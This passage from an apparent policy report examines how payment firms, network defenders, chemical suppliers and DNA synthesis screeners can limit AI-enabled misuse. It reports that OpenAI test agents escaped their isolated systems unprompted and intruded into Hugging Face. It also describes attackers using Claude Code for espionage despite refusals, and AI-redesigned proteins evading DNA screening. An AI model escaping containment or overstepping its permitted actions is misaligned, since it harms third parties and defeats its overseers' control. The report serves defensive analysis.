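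Payment firms can reply that they already have to choose their merchants. They are liable for some of the losses that dishonest merchants cause, and a firm that knowingly processes payments for an abusive service helps keep it running. These are good reasons to let them refuse a service sold for making fake nude images of strangers, but they don't justify refusing everyone who sells sexual material. The objection remains strong when a firm acts to protect its reputation or follows a campaigner's taste.

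Payment firms would have much less of this discretion if they could refuse only merchants that sell something unlawful or advertise a service as a way to break the law. This test would protect legal adult films and unpleasant games, but it is difficult to apply across borders. Jarvis notes that the UK has made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. US federal law punishes publishing such images, so a site that only makes them may be lawful in many states. A payment firm could refuse payments from customers in countries where the service is illegal and continue to accept others. Or it could explicitly ban nudify tools in its terms everywhere, which would be easier to defend under the FTC's standard than an unexplained refusal.

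A merchant should also receive notice of which product broke which rule, who made the decision, and how long the merchant has to fix the problem. This would have let Itch.io remove particular games without hiding the rest. Notice makes less sense for a site with no lawful business, because its operator would use the time to find another way to get paid.

Appeals matter because closing an account can ruin an honest business before anyone corrects the mistake. Suppose a shop takes £50,000 a month and its bank holds back 10% of that for 180 days. The bank would be holding about £30,000 when it closed the account, and the shop would have to find a new bank despite having a closure on its record. The appeal should go to a new reviewer, as with suspended AI accounts, and should take days at most. The bank should release any money it doesn't need for refunds.

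### Misuse that payment firms cannot stop

Payment firms can't block misuse that costs nothing. Someone who runs an open-weight image model on his own computer doesn't need to pay anyone. Nudify sites typically give new users one to five free images, so a pupil who wants to humiliate one classmate may never need to pay. Cutting off payments can still make the free images harder to find over time, because site operators use customers' payments to rent computers and reward the people who promote the site.

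Payment firms and banks can do little more when the purchase is ordinary. A misuser may pay $20 for a chatbot subscription, as millions of honest customers do, and the card company doesn't see what he asks the chatbot. If he buys a chemical from a general supplier, his bank may see the shop's name and the price but not what he bought. To block such purchases, the bank would have to refuse all payments to the shop, so the supplier, who knows what he ordered, has to decide whether to sell it to him.

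## What cybersecurity defenders can do

Network intruders may not need anything from a supplier who could refuse them, so stopping them is mainly up to whoever runs the network. The network's defences work the same way whichever AI model an intruder uses, and therefore don't rely on any AI company's safeguards.

AI companies find cyber misuse unusually hard to refuse because defenders need the same help as attackers, including help studying the malicious code that intruders leave behind. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it first asked commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and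 now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

### The defences an intruder meets

Attackers' methods have changed less than their speed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intrusions between December 2025 and August 2026 that relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and outdated software. None needed an entirely new technique, but AI let individuals do work that used to take a team, and against many victims at once. Familiar defences are therefore still worth having, although speed weakens some much more than others.

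Many intrusions start with an email. The recipient's email provider can check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims to come from, and can scan its links and attachments. AI does little to defeat these checks because they don't depend on how well the message is written. Filters that look for wording from earlier attacks work less well because a model can write a different message to every victim. Companies that sell domains can suspend one that imitates a bank or a ministry, but attackers can now replace it quickly. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage used AI to register domains and send phishing emails. Email providers can respond by distrusting all newly registered domains, but this delays legitimate messages from new businesses.

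Attackers also rent servers from cloud companies. A cloud host that suspends an attacker's account stops whatever he is running there, and its records may help investigators identify him. Suspension is less of a setback for an automated attack, because software can set up the same operation on another host within minutes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived virtual machines, so shutting down any one of them would have achieved little.

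Software makers can do more than either, because when they fix a flaw, the patch protects everyone who installs it. But attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw. Suppose a company installs patches 30 days after their release, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 10, it would have to install patches within 11 days of release.

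The target itself is responsible for the remaining defences. Attackers gain least from speed against a good login system. A passkey, which replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, won't work on a fake website, however convincing the site is. Attackers can still steal the tokens that keep people and programs logged in, and automation lets them test stolen tokens in bulk. Tokens that expire quickly and open only a few systems limit the damage.

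If defenders separate a network into parts, an intruder who gets into one part has to break through again to reach the next. This used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but AI is making it faster. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The analysis found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, not just to get in.

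Attackers' speed most weakens detection tools that recognise malicious programs from earlier attacks. GTG-20006 used AI to rebuild its programs whenever a security product recognised them, potentially faster than defenders could update the product. Tools that detect unusual behaviour should be more effective against fast attacks, because thousands of rapid actions are unlike an employee's normal work. They help only if a person or an automatic system responds to their alerts in time.

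Backups let an organisation recover from damage however quickly an attacker causes it, provided the attacker couldn't reach them. In one of Anthropic's cases, an activist tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the activist back in. Backups also can't stop criminals from publishing stolen data, which many now threaten to do.

These inner defences often share a weakness. If one administrator's account controls logins, monitoring and backups, whoever takes over that account can disable all three. Keeping at least one backup offline or under a separate account removes this weakness at little cost.

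### Who noticed three intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

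The model's refusals did not stop the group. Anthropic eventually detected it through monitoring because the activity had gone on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company investigated and banned accounts as it identified them. It told the authorities, industry partners and, where it considered this appropriate, the affected organisations. It does not say when the campaign began or whether any target had already noticed, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the monitoring worked or whether the targets' own defences were effective. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the group used Claude instead of running an open-weight model on its own computers.

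A target may have only hours to stop an intrusion, as a criminal case from 2026 shows. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts involved and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. It chose its most notable cases for publication, so most intrusions are probably slower.

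The same criminals stole their victims' keys to AI models and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks could not have prevented this, because the requests appeared to come from a genuine customer. Organisations should therefore protect their AI keys as carefully as important passwords and watch for use they can't explain.

The attack on Hugging Face was an accident rather than misuse. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of its agents, without being told to, got out of their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected the warning signs, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and linked its agents to the attack the next day, according to the company's *The Hugging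 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The target therefore identified the attack before the developer did, even though the agents were running on the developer's own systems. In the GTG-1002 case, the developer's monitoring is the only safeguard known to have detected the attack. Relying only on the developer's monitoring or only on the target's would have missed one of these attacks.

Hugging Face also benefited from using AI in its response. Its models helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. But the agents had already moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

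### The pace that defenders face

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet say whether these results marked the start of a faster trend.

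AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI then built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

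The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that some Windows protections were off and that the software lacked recent updates. A misconfigured router also undid much of the network's separation by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

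Many organisations have no security team on duty at night. An office that closes at six on Friday evening and reopens at nine on Monday morning is empty for 63 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, so either model could finish before anyone read an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try many networks and give up on the difficult ones.

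### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release can give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic (2026) began this on 7 April with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company withheld the model from public release, and in May it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

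Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and published these figures for high- and critical-severity flaws on 22 May:

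| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the flaws unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% of the reported flaws were counted as patched, partly because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Flaws of this severity took two weeks on average to patch. Companies fixing their own code were faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

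A patch still protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's figures don't include how many did. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. An organisation that updates its software every three months can end up installing the patch weeks after those details are public.

OpenAI launched its equivalent programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. The company had already reported that its security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity flaws, according to Quartz (2026). In June OpenAI put more of its effort into patching, arguing that "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone" (ITPro, *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*).

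In August OpenAI added Daybreak Red, a level of access above Daybreak Blue that gives approved specialists GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2%, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI used the new model to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google fixed. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and in August it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

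Defenders' head start may be short. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, including the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap applies to Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would have been due between August and November 2026. Defenders would have had less than three months between Anthropic's May figures and the earliest of those dates.

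Evidence that the delay prevented attacks is hard to find. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models or on Fable, another of its most capable models. This is encouraging, but attackers had already done serious harm with Anthropic's less capable models, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models. The patches are a more certain benefit because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the head start ends.

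Early access goes first to large organisations, which is sensible when their software runs on millions of other people's computers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That still leaves out nearly every hospital, school and small business. OpenAI acknowledges that too many defenders lack access to the best models, and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Even with subsidised access, a town council that receives a list of 200 flaws needs someone who can decide which to fix first. It may also have to pass identity checks to use restricted models.

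### Whether small organisations can keep up

AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its code before release, when attackers have no access to it. Anthropic expects this to make important software far more secure in the long run, but considers the present dangerous because people are finding flaws much faster than they can patch them.

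Small organisations are most at risk during that period. Many were once not worth attacking, because a skilled criminal could earn more elsewhere. When AI does most of the work, attacking a small accountancy firm may become worthwhile. The firm may also run old software that its supplier no longer updates, and have nobody responsible for replacing it.

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, watch their systems continuously, and disconnect old systems they cannot update or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency acknowledged none of this was new. Unlike a bank, a clinic with one part-time technician can't hire people to do this work, so it should start with measures that need little attention once set up: automatic updates, passkeys,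 an offline backup, and removing internet access from anything that doesn't need it. Automatic updates occasionally break something, but for most small organisations that is less dangerous than going a month without a patch.

Software suppliers can take over much of the remaining work. If a clinic uses a records system that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can patch it for every customer on the same day and pay for staff to watch it at night. But a supplier that holds many customers' data is also a more valuable target. When the GTG-50014 criminals breached one such supplier, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A clinic choosing a supplier should ask how quickly it installs patches, who answers its alerts at weekends, and whether a breach of one customer's data would expose everyone else's.

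## What suppliers of chemicals and synthetic DNA can do

Unlike a network intruder, someone planning a bombing, a poisoning or a biological attack usually has to obtain materials. A supplier can refuse to provide them even if the attacker runs an open-weight model and has restored knowledge that its developer filtered out.

He also needs equipment and practical skill. If AI could quickly teach beginners the skill, suppliers would have many more people to stop.

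### How far AI help takes a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

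The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

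Participants with AI did better on easier measures. With AI, 69% of participants grew cells, compared with 55% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People with AI requested their materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

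The trial also left out the part of the work that suppliers control. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list, while a misuser would have to find a laboratory and persuade several firms to sell the materials. A beginner working alone would therefore probably have made less progress than the participants, though one with a newer model might make more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

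Automation could also reduce the need for skill. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. A misuser who can pay another laboratory to do the manual work needs much less manual skill himself. That laboratory is then also a gatekeeper, and should check its customers as carefully as a firm that sells materials should.

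### The chemical supplier's job

A chemical supplier first has to know which of its products someone could turn into a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers those with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Governments declare what their industries do with these chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of the sites.

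Suppliers can use the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules to identify which orders need the most care, but the schedules were designed for governments and industrial plants and are little help to a shop selling a single bottle. The treaty also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so a supplier can't assume that an unlisted product is safe to sell to every customer.

For explosives, EU Regulation 2019/1148 gives shops much more specific duties. It has applied since February 2021 and divides precursors into restricted and reportable ones. Members of the public may not buy restricted precursors above set concentrations, although a member state can license people to buy some of them up to a higher limit. Anyone may buy reportable precursors, but suppliers must watch for suspicious orders of both kinds.

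| Step | What a careful supplier does | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Know the products | Marks controlled chemicals in its stock system, including mixtures that contain them | Tell business customers when a product is restricted |
| Check the customer and purpose | Confirms who is buying and whether the use makes sense | For restricted precursors, ask a private buyer for a licence, or a business buyer for identification, line of business and intended use |
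| Notice unusual orders | Compares the order with what such customers normally buy | Have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions |
| Refuse | Turns down the sale, or delays it while checking | Refuse private buyers of restricted precursors who have no licence |
| Report | Tells the authorities about attempts as well as sales | Report suspicious transactions within 24 hours |
| Secure the stock | Locks it up and counts it | Report thefts and significant losses within 24 hours |

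Reporting is the easiest step to neglect, because the supplier has already protected itself by refusing the sale. But if it doesn't report the attempt, the customer can try another supplier that doesn't know about the refusal. The EU's reporting rules therefore cover attempted purchases as well as completed ones.

Online marketplaces also have to report suspicious transactions, and must help ensure that their sellers know the rules. A marketplace can notice when one customer buys a little of the same precursor from each of five sellers, which no individual seller can. It has less opportunity to question a buyer than a shopkeeper does, so its checks depend heavily on how well it labels products and connects orders.

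The number of reports suppliers make is a poor measure of how well these controls work. A rise may mean that more people are trying to buy precursors, that suppliers have become more careful, or that they are reporting harmless customers to protect themselves. An inspector can learn more by trying to buy a restricted product without a licence, which tests directly whether the seller refuses. A regulator should repeat such tests across large chains, small shops and online sellers, because a one-person business on a marketplace may not apply the same checks as a national chain.

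Chemicals are hard to control because nearly all buyers have legitimate uses for them. Farmers, cleaners, jewellers and hobbyists buy precursors, and a seller who questioned them all would soon lose customers to competitors who didn't. The EU regulation sets concentration limits so that people can still buy weaker products for household use, but it covers only explosives precursors and leaves poisons to other laws. Great Britain licenses both under the Poisons Act 1972, which is simpler for a shop that sells both.

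### The lapse of the US chemical security programme

US federal controls concentrated on guarding large stocks of chemicals. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards, on matters such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, says the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Inspectors were supposed to visit each covered site every two years.

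The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, although nobody had shown that the programme was useless. According to MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, a notice from a Maryland security centre, senators left for the summer without taking up a House bill to renew it. Three years later, the programme had still not returned. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, can no longer make sites report their chemicals, inspect them, or order them to fix a weakness, so each company now decides how much security it needs.

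CISA still offers voluntary help, but much less than before. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. One recalled that its former contact had quickly brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when a campfire spread to its plant's fence.

Companies and CISA officials described the end of terrorist vetting as the biggest loss. Companies can check a worker's criminal record, but only the government can compare the worker's name with the terrorist watchlist. CISA checked about 500,000 people and found 13 matches, or about one in 38,000. The vetting cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match.

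These figures can support either side. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and there were only 13. But a single insider at a plant that stores toxic gas could kill many people, and $500,000 a year is very little for a national programme. The figures also leave out anyone who didn't apply for a job because they expected the check. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary version of the check. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, rejected the recommendation and pointed out that the legal framework behind the old programme no longer exists.

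### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the federal criminal complaint, he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with sending him an explosive precursor that is also used in fertiliser. The second man died in custody before trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

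AI attracted much of the attention, but it is unclear how much the chatbot helped. Bombers had used the same precursor for decades before chatbots existed, and instructions were available elsewhere. The model may therefore have added little risk, though a refusal or a closer look at his account might have delayed him.

The missing layer of defence was at the point of sale. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of this precursor and register its buyers and sellers. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never put them into force, so no federal rule required sellers to ask private customers why they wanted the chemical or to report unusual orders. The EU restricts the same precursor, so a private buyer there would have had to deceive a seller, find one who ignored the law, or steal the chemical.

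CFATS dealt with security at sites with large stocks of chemicals, so renewing it would not have filled this gap by itself. Renewal might have made theft from a warehouse harder, but prosecutors described purchases and deliveries. Strict rules for chemical plants do not necessarily stop a private customer from ordering a precursor to his home.

EU-style rules might not have stopped the attack either, because farmers can buy the precursor and an accomplice could have posed as one. But the buyer would have had to give a name, a business and a purpose, which the seller could have checked and investigators could have followed up.

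### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online, and a supplier can learn much more from such an order than from one for fertiliser, because the customer has to send the exact genetic sequence. The supplier can compare that sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the process from a DNA manufacturer's point of view. If software finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence.

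Customer checks matter as much as screening software, because suppliers often can't decide whether to refuse an order from the sequence alone. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Under UK guidance, suppliers should confirm the customer's identity for every order and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). For some sequences, customers must also prove they are legally allowed to have them.

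Many suppliers may not do any of this, and a misuser needs only one that will sell to him. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders that go unchecked may be lower than nine in ten, because the 69 include large companies and some of the others may screen privately.

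Suppliers that screen orders can also fail badly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's DNA. Of the 38 suppliers that received orders, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group that has agreed on common screening rules. Sequence software alone does not explain this result, since a basic check on the customer should have raised doubts about an organisation without a laboratory.

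Splitting an order can hide its purpose from a supplier, much as splitting a request can hide it from an AI company. A supplier judges only the part it receives, and rules often exempt the shortest pieces. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that laboratory methods have improved so much in recent months that screening only long sequences is no longer sufficient. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening and helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Suppliers could catch more split orders by screening shorter pieces, comparing a customer's orders over time, and sharing warnings with each other. But screening shorter pieces would require more checks and probably cause more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to appear in harmless organisms too.

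Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Once a company has sold one, no supplier sees what the owner makes, so the machine itself has to check each job. These machines are spreading. The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements* announces new distributors in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, and promotes the machine as a way to avoid long deliveries from abroad. That benefits honest laboratories, but Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody works full-time on securing such machines.

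### Screening sequences that AI has redesigned

Software that looks for similarity to known dangers may miss a protein that AI has redesigned to look different but work the same way. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations tested this in an October 2025 paper in *Science*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the designs through the screening software that DNA suppliers use.

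Before the repairs, some of the programs missed many of the redesigned proteins. Afterwards, the programs caught on average about 97% of those that seemed most likely to still work. The software's developers distributed the repairs before the paper appeared, so suppliers could install them before potential misusers read about the weakness.

The researchers did not make the proteins or show that any of them would be dangerous. Anyone who wanted to misuse them would have to find that out for himself, which takes the kind of laboratory skill that most participants in the trial lacked. The 97% figure is an average for one set of designs. Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests on redesigned sequences in smaller pieces, results varied between programs, and that such pieces remain difficult to detect.

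Someone who gets past an AI company's safeguards might use the same AI system to disguise a DNA order, so DNA screening is less independent of those safeguards than a chemical supplier's check is. Many DNA suppliers also rely on the same few screening programs, so a flaw in one program, or a fix for it, can affect many suppliers at once. Checking who the customer is does not depend on the sequence, so it becomes more valuable as sequences get harder to judge.

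Some researchers want screening software to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. Any such software will need regular updates as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free screening system, predicts that advances in protein design will gradually make screening less effective.

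### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a new DNA screening policy to replace its 2024 framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised.

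Under the policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will also independently test the screening programs and send mock attackers to test the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The rules take effect in stages until October 2027.

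| Place | Rule | Who must follow it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buy only from certified suppliers that screen orders and customers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screen sequences and customers, including buyers of benchtop machines | Nobody is obliged to, because the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
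| European Union | Screen orders and report suspicious ones, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The main gap in the US policy is that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to the whole market. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will meanwhile decide to screen every customer, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a summary of coverage by *Science*. A supplier with many federally funded customers may find that simpler than running two systems, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to do it.

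Machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the rest. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Without that money, the country could have strict rules but nobody to test whether suppliers follow them.

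US rules can still affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. A foreign company would have to screen to sell to Americans, and might then screen everyone. But a foreign supplier with no US customers would lose nothing by ignoring the rules. China has no national rules, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

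### What screening costs honest suppliers and laboratories

A DNA company that screens carefully pays for software and staff, makes some customers wait and turns down some sales. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster. Gammack therefore wants the law to require all DNA companies to screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that made the same demand, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

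The manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence than the AI companies' that the burden is bearable, because AI companies would not have to bear it. But large manufacturers may also gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to follow, as Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge.

Suppose, for illustration, that software flags 1% of orders and each flag takes an expert two hours to resolve. A company with 10,000 orders a week would have 100 flags and need about five full-time reviewers. A company with 200 orders a week would have two flags, or four hours of work, but would still need someone who knows enough virology to judge them. A small supplier can therefore find screening harder than a large one, even though it has far less to review. Shared reviewers and free software could help. The free system mentioned above is also designed to keep customers' sequences private, which matters to companies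 whose designs are trade secrets.

False alarms mainly affect laboratories that study dangerous organisms, including those that develop vaccines against them. A delay of a few days can hold up an experiment, and a small university may have no biosafety office to answer a supplier's questions. Esvelt expects the US policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Approving a laboratory in advance for the organisms it works on would avoid repeated questions. The supplier would still need to look into orders outside that field and confirm that each order came from the real laboratory.

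It could be a long time before every supplier adopts the best available screening. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that suppliers with few resources start with a basic sequence check, simple identity checks and good records, and add more later. They worry that if rules demand the most advanced methods from the start, suppliers in poorer countries may not take part. A basic check could stop a beginner who orders a known pathogen under his own name, though it won't stop a skilled biologist.

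Even perfect DNA screening would leave other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gronvall points out that people can alter existing DNA without ordering new sequences. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Monrad and colleagues plan to extend their work to suppliers of live pathogens and to companies that do laboratory work for others.

Suppliers want to keep misusers from finding out which of them might let an order through. This conflicts with the openness that lets outsiders judge whether a safeguard works, because misusers could use a public list of suppliers that failed a test to choose where to order. A regulator can publish how many suppliers failed and how serious the failures were, give each company its own result privately, and name a company only after it has had time to fix the problem.

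## Passing on warnings and deciding who must act

A chemical supplier that refuses an odd order and an AI company that blocks a worrying question may be dealing with the same person, but usually neither knows it. Each company knows about only one of the two incidents, and anyone who saw both together would be alarmed.

Suppose one customer in a million is planning a poisoning, and that these customers are 100 times as likely as others to ask a chatbot a certain kind of question and 100 times as likely to place a certain kind of order. Either act alone raises the chance that a customer is planning a poisoning to about one in 10,000, and few people would call the police on those odds. If the same customer does both, the chance rises to about one in 100, which would justify at least a closer look.

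This calculation is correct only if honest customers' questions and orders are unrelated, but a pest controller asks about poisons because he buys them. If every honest customer who placed the order had also asked the question, the warning about the question would add no evidence of misuse to the warning about the order. Whoever combines the warnings therefore has to find out whether the customer has an ordinary reason for both the question and the order.

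### What a firm has to decide before it refers someone

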